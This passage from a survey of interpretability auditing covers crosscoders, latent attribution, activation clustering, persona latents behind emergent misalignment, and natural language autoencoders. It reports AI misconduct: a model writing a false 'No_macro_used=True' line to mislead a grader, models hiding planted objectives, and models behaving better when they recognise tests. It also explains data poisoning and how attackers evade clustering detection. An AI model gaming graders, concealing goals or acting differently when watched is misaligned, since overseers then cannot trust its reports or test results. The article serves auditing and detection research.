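Two versions of a model share nearly everything, so using latents to represent a small change does little to reduce a crosscoder's squared error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some latents for the differences. On ten models with planted behaviours, including one that hides a word, it found a relevant latent in all ten. An earlier variant did so in six of the models, and two standard crosscoders did so in five and four. A latent counted if its top examples and the effect of steering with it matched the behaviour. This shows that the dictionary contained the right latent, but an auditor would still have to pick it out without knowing the behaviour.

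Comparison with an unaltered model can also reveal false leads. One researcher used a public copy of the auditing-game model to compare SAE latents on 3,573 pairs of replies, one concealing the objective and one confessing it. Among the latents reported, the one with the largest difference was more active on the concealing replies, but the difference was half as large when the unaltered model processed the same text. So part of the difference came from the wording of the replies, such as polite deflection, rather than from the planted objective.

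Szablewski and colleagues found that comparing two models generally worked better than examining one alone, but they note that many real models have no natural counterpart for comparison. Even when a developer has an earlier checkpoint, ordinary training changes many things, and the unwanted trait may be a small part of the difference.

OpenAI had previously compared models by selecting the SAE latents whose activity changed most and then steering with each one to see whether it produced the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour, so this selection can miss the ones that do. Rumbelow's "Sure" region for the "chair" model shows that clustering has the same problem.

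Their alternative, latent attribution, estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular reply. For a latent with dictionary vector d, the estimate at one token of the prompt is

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the reply is more likely. The first factor measures how much increasing the activation along d helps produce the reply, and the second measures how far that activation is above average. Suppose latent A is 5 above average with a slope g·d of −0.01, and latent B is 1 above average with a slope of −0.3. Their attributions are 0.05 and 0.3, so attribution ranks B first, even though a ranking by change in activity could put A first.

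Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this estimate over the prompt and subtracted its value for a good reply to the same prompt. One test used 35 pairs of replies from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The other used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In both tests, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation did. The same latent came first in both tests, and it was associated with outrage and provocative language.

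Attribution needs only one model, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour. In an open-ended audit, auditors have to find those examples before they can use attribution.

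## Discoveries in models without planted secrets

Without a planted secret, auditors have no known answer to check their findings against. To confirm a finding, they have to change the input or the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, or trace the behaviour to its training data. In most published cases, someone had already noticed an odd behaviour, and searching the model's internals helped explain it.

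### Clustered heatmaps and poisoned labels

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps rather than activations. A heatmap scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's decision. The researchers computed heatmaps for all the images of a class, shrank them to a common size and grouped them by similarity. A person could then look at a few heatmaps per group instead of all of them.

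For a classifier trained on a public set of photographs, the heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted a copyright tag at the edge of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it.

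This convincingly confirms the fault, but the team had already noticed the tag in 2016 while looking at individual heatmaps, so clustering mainly saved labour. Later work applied the method to much larger image collections and found similar shortcuts, including a watermark on pictures of cartons.

Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2018, is a method for finding poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training set, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network behaves normally except on stickered stop signs, which it classifies as speed-limit signs. To find the poisoned images, the auditor records the last hidden layer's activations for all training images labelled "speed limit", reduces these to a few dimensions and runs k-means with k = 2. The network uses different features to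 classify real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs, so their activations tend to fall into different clusters.

K-means returns two groups even if nobody has tampered with the data, so the auditor needs a further check. A clean class tends to split into groups of similar size, whereas poisoned images usually form a much smaller group. The auditor can also retrain the network without the suspect group and then run the new network on those images. If it classifies most of them as stop signs, their original labels were probably false.

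The method worked well on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, but the researchers had poisoned the data themselves. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later showed that attackers can make the two groups much harder to separate by adding some images that have the trigger but keep the correct label. Very rare poison would also be a problem, because k-means handles rare groups poorly.

### Harmful requests before and after instruction tuning

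The clearest discovery from Exemplar Partitioning in ordinary models concerns harmful requests. Rumbelow combined 1,176 harmful requests from public safety benchmarks with an equal number of harmless instructions, and recorded the activation of each prompt's last token in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rumbelow used versions of both models from before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Rumbelow built the regions without using the harmful and harmless labels, then counted how many harmful prompts lay in regions with no harmless ones.

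Before tuning, the share was between 2% and 23% across Gemma's layers, and it peaked at 53% in Llama. At the best layers of the tuned models, it rose to 99 to 100%, compared with 27% for clustering on words alone. The tuned models also had more regions, which makes pure regions easier to get, but that doesn't account for the whole difference. One layer of the original Llama had 59 regions and a share of 38%, while a layer of the tuned Llama had 65 regions and a share of 87%.

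The comparison may still exaggerate what tuning changed. Rumbelow put every prompt in chat format, which the original models had not been tuned to handle. Those models may have separated harmful requests better at the words of the request than at the formatting at the end.

The requests also clustered differently in the two tuned models, forming 37 regions in Gemma (averaging 31.5 prompts each) and 91 in Llama (averaging 12.9). To compare the regions, Rumbelow took the prompt behind each Gemma region's exemplar, found the Llama region containing it, and checked whether the prompt behind that Llama region's exemplar was in the original Gemma region. At the best layers, 25 of the 37 regions passed, compared with an average of 2.9 when prompts were randomly re-paired between the models.

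The tuned models sometimes answered harmful requests. Of those they answered, 32 of 34 in Gemma and 75 of 78 in Llama still lay in wholly harmful regions. Nearly all harmful requests lay in such regions, so this mainly shows that the answered ones weren't exceptions. But it also suggests that when a model fails to refuse, it has usually still distinguished the request from harmless ones, which agrees with earlier work using labelled examples. An auditor could investigate such failures by examining what happens after the model makes that distinction. However, Rumbelow knew from the start which prompts were harmful, so the result provides little evidence about finding problems that nobody has already identified.

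### Persona latents behind emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The training examples contained only code, and it wasn't clear why they changed the model's answers on other subjects.

Later that year, researchers at OpenAI looked for an explanation by comparing the activity of SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after the harmful training, on prompts that produced the malicious answers. They steered with each of the 1,000 latents, out of about 2 million, whose activity had increased most. One latent had an especially strong effect. In ordinary text it activated on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent.

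Adding this latent's vector to the activations of the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting the vector from the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. When the researchers gave a reasoning model similar training, it also sometimes wrote in its reasoning about taking on a "bad boy" persona. The SAE came from a model without the harmful training, so the results suggest that this training strengthened a character the model had already learned from ordinary text.

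The steering tests make this one of the better-supported SAE findings, but the search was much narrower than an open-ended audit. The researchers were looking only for the cause of a behaviour they already knew about, and they had prompts that triggered it and a clean version of the model for comparison.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Anthropic's safety tests, also in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than its predecessors but sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended partly on recognising the tests.

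Anthropic's researchers compared the activity of SAE latents on transcripts of misalignment tests early and late in the model's post-training. Some of the latents whose activity increased most were related to fake or suspicious content. The researchers then suppressed these and related representations while the model took the tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often, which is evidence that test awareness was affecting the results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called this work an influential case study.

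Anthropic also suppressed test awareness without the SAE, using vectors made by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. Making these vectors requires someone to name test awareness first. The SAE comparison showed, without a named target, that latents related to test awareness were among those that had changed most.

### Turning activations into text

Clusters and latents both need labels before an auditor can use them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns each activation directly into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to recover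 the activation. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. The arrangement resembles an SAE, with written text in place of a list of active latents. Ordinary gradient descent can train the reconstructor, but not the verbalizer, because the error can't pass backwards through a choice of words. The researchers therefore trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that led to a smaller error.

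This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer produced nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written. The explained variance was then about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. They also checked whether the explanations carried information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

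### What NLAs found in Claude audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one transcript with a Russian reply, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. In five transcripts with five different languages, the explanations repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

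Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is unusually good confirmation, because the evidence came from outside the model and the NLA had suggested what to look for.

In another case, SAE latents confirmed a lead from an NLA. Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. Given a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then made an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributed to an output. A latent for "ends in 91" was already active on the original question, and it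 influenced the answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output.

The evidence about motives is weaker. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. The code is enough to establish that the statement was false, but not why the model added it. Supporting evidence came from an experiment on Opus 4.6, in which a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often. But small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment couldn't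 be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs also suggest that models recognise tests more often than their written output shows. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLA explanations showed signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

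These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript as aware if even one explanation mentioned a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from test awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and making the prompts of eleven tests more realistic never raised it. But in a blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, so the measure can also be too low.

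Here the researchers had decided beforehand to look for test awareness and were measuring how common it was. The language-switching case is closer to an open-ended search, though it too began with behaviour someone had noticed.

### How NLAs compare with clusters and SAEs

An NLA can describe a combination of concepts without a dedicated region or latent for that combination. For the earlier token from a flattering French text, it could write that the text is French and flatters the reader. It could also describe a concept too rare to get its own dictionary vector, if the verbalizer can express it in words.

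Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new test on the auditing-game model, whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the invented documents about those errors. Without access to the training data, an AI agent identified the objective in 12 to 15% of runs with the NLA, but in less than 3% with only other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

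The NLA had an advantage because its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. The advantage is legitimate, since an auditor of a real model could make such a copy too, but the two methods didn't start from the same information. The agent with the NLA still failed in at least 85% of runs. The results also depended on the layer, as an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

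The main drawback is that NLA explanations can contain false statements. One explanation mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Broad themes are right more often than details such as names and quotations, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's motives that way. An SAE label can also mislead, but the auditor can check it against the examples that activate the latent, just as they can check a cluster against its members. An NLA explanation has no equivalent set of examples, and the verbalizer might add an inference that the activation didn't contain.

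Some information may also be hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that can't describe its own hidden trigger, although other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. Clustering might separate such activations even if nobody could label the group. An NLA also describes one activation at a time, so it doesn't list everything the model represents. An auditor could get an overview by clustering or searching a large set of explanations, but someone has to generate them first.

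### The cost of building, labelling and reading

The table gives one example of the work each method involves. The models differ in size, so the rows are not a controlled comparison.

| | Exemplar Partitioning | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B, tuned | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-27B |
| Building | 3.6 million tokens, no gradient training | 4 billion tokens, about a million training steps | initial training, then 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors |
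| Items to label | 5,796 regions | 16,384 latents | none |
| Reading a new activation | compare with the exemplars | one pass through the encoder | generate about 500 tokens |

Rumbelow cautions that token counts don't measure total computation, because Exemplar Partitioning also has to calculate distances. In this example, those calculations add little, since comparing one activation with 5,796 exemplars takes about 13 million multiplications, while running Gemma-2-2B on one token takes more than a billion. The low token count therefore probably does mean much less computation overall. This would most help an auditor who wanted a separate dictionary for each kind of text, or a second build to check the first. Popular open models already have public SAEs, which an auditor can use without having to build one.

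Labelling regions can take more tokens than building them. If a language model reads 1,000 tokens of examples for each item, labelling 5,796 regions takes about 6 million tokens, more than Exemplar Partitioning used to find them. Labelling 16,384 latents takes about 16 million, and labelling 2 million latents takes 2 billion. Scoring the labels takes additional tokens, but the auditor only has to label and score each dictionary once.

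An NLA needs no labels, but it has to generate new text for every activation it explains. Labeling the SAE's latents would take 16 million tokens, enough for an NLA to explain only about 33,000 activations. Explaining every token of a 500-token reply produces about 250,000 tokens of text, far more than a person would want to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which passages to explain. SAEs and clusters are better suited to scanning a large collection for the activations worth explaining.

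The auditor's time may be the tightest limit. At a minute per label, reading all 5,796 regions would take about 97 hours, and reading 16,384 latents about 273 hours. In practice, auditors rank the items and read the top of the list, as OpenAI did with its 1,000 latents. A dictionary that takes little compute to build doesn't help much if the ranking puts the important region near the bottom.

### Why laboratories changed their priorities

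Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority in March 2025, in the post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had hoped that classifiers built on SAE latents would recognise harmful intent in prompts unlike their training examples. Simple linear classifiers on the original activations did better and needed much less compute. The team still thought SAEs could be useful for exploring a model, which fits the argument that they are better suited to unknown concepts than to known ones.

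In December 2025, the same team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now chooses problems where it has a comparative advantage and measures progress on tasks with testable results. Under this approach, a method has to outperform simpler alternatives on a useful task, and a plausible set of labels isn't enough.

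Anthropic kept working on SAEs for longer and published its turn-averaged SAEs in June 2026. By December, its interpretability team had also moved away from trying to fully explain models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Full explanations of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and practical tools were needed more urgently. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so its output reveals less. Investigators also had to work out why AI systems had attacked real computers in recent incidents.

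Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that do this, but the company doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. The shift toward translation is therefore a reason to doubt that a complete dictionary is achievable, but it isn't evidence that SAEs or clusters fail to generate leads.

Some researchers remain optimistic about explaining whole networks without a learned dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most individual neurons are understandable. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. Roughly 90% of these units had one main role, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how much weak activity the auditor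 ignores and on what counts as one role. If they hold up, an auditor could skip building a dictionary and would have the same units to study every time. But Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such neurons, so the auditor would still need a good way to choose which to read.
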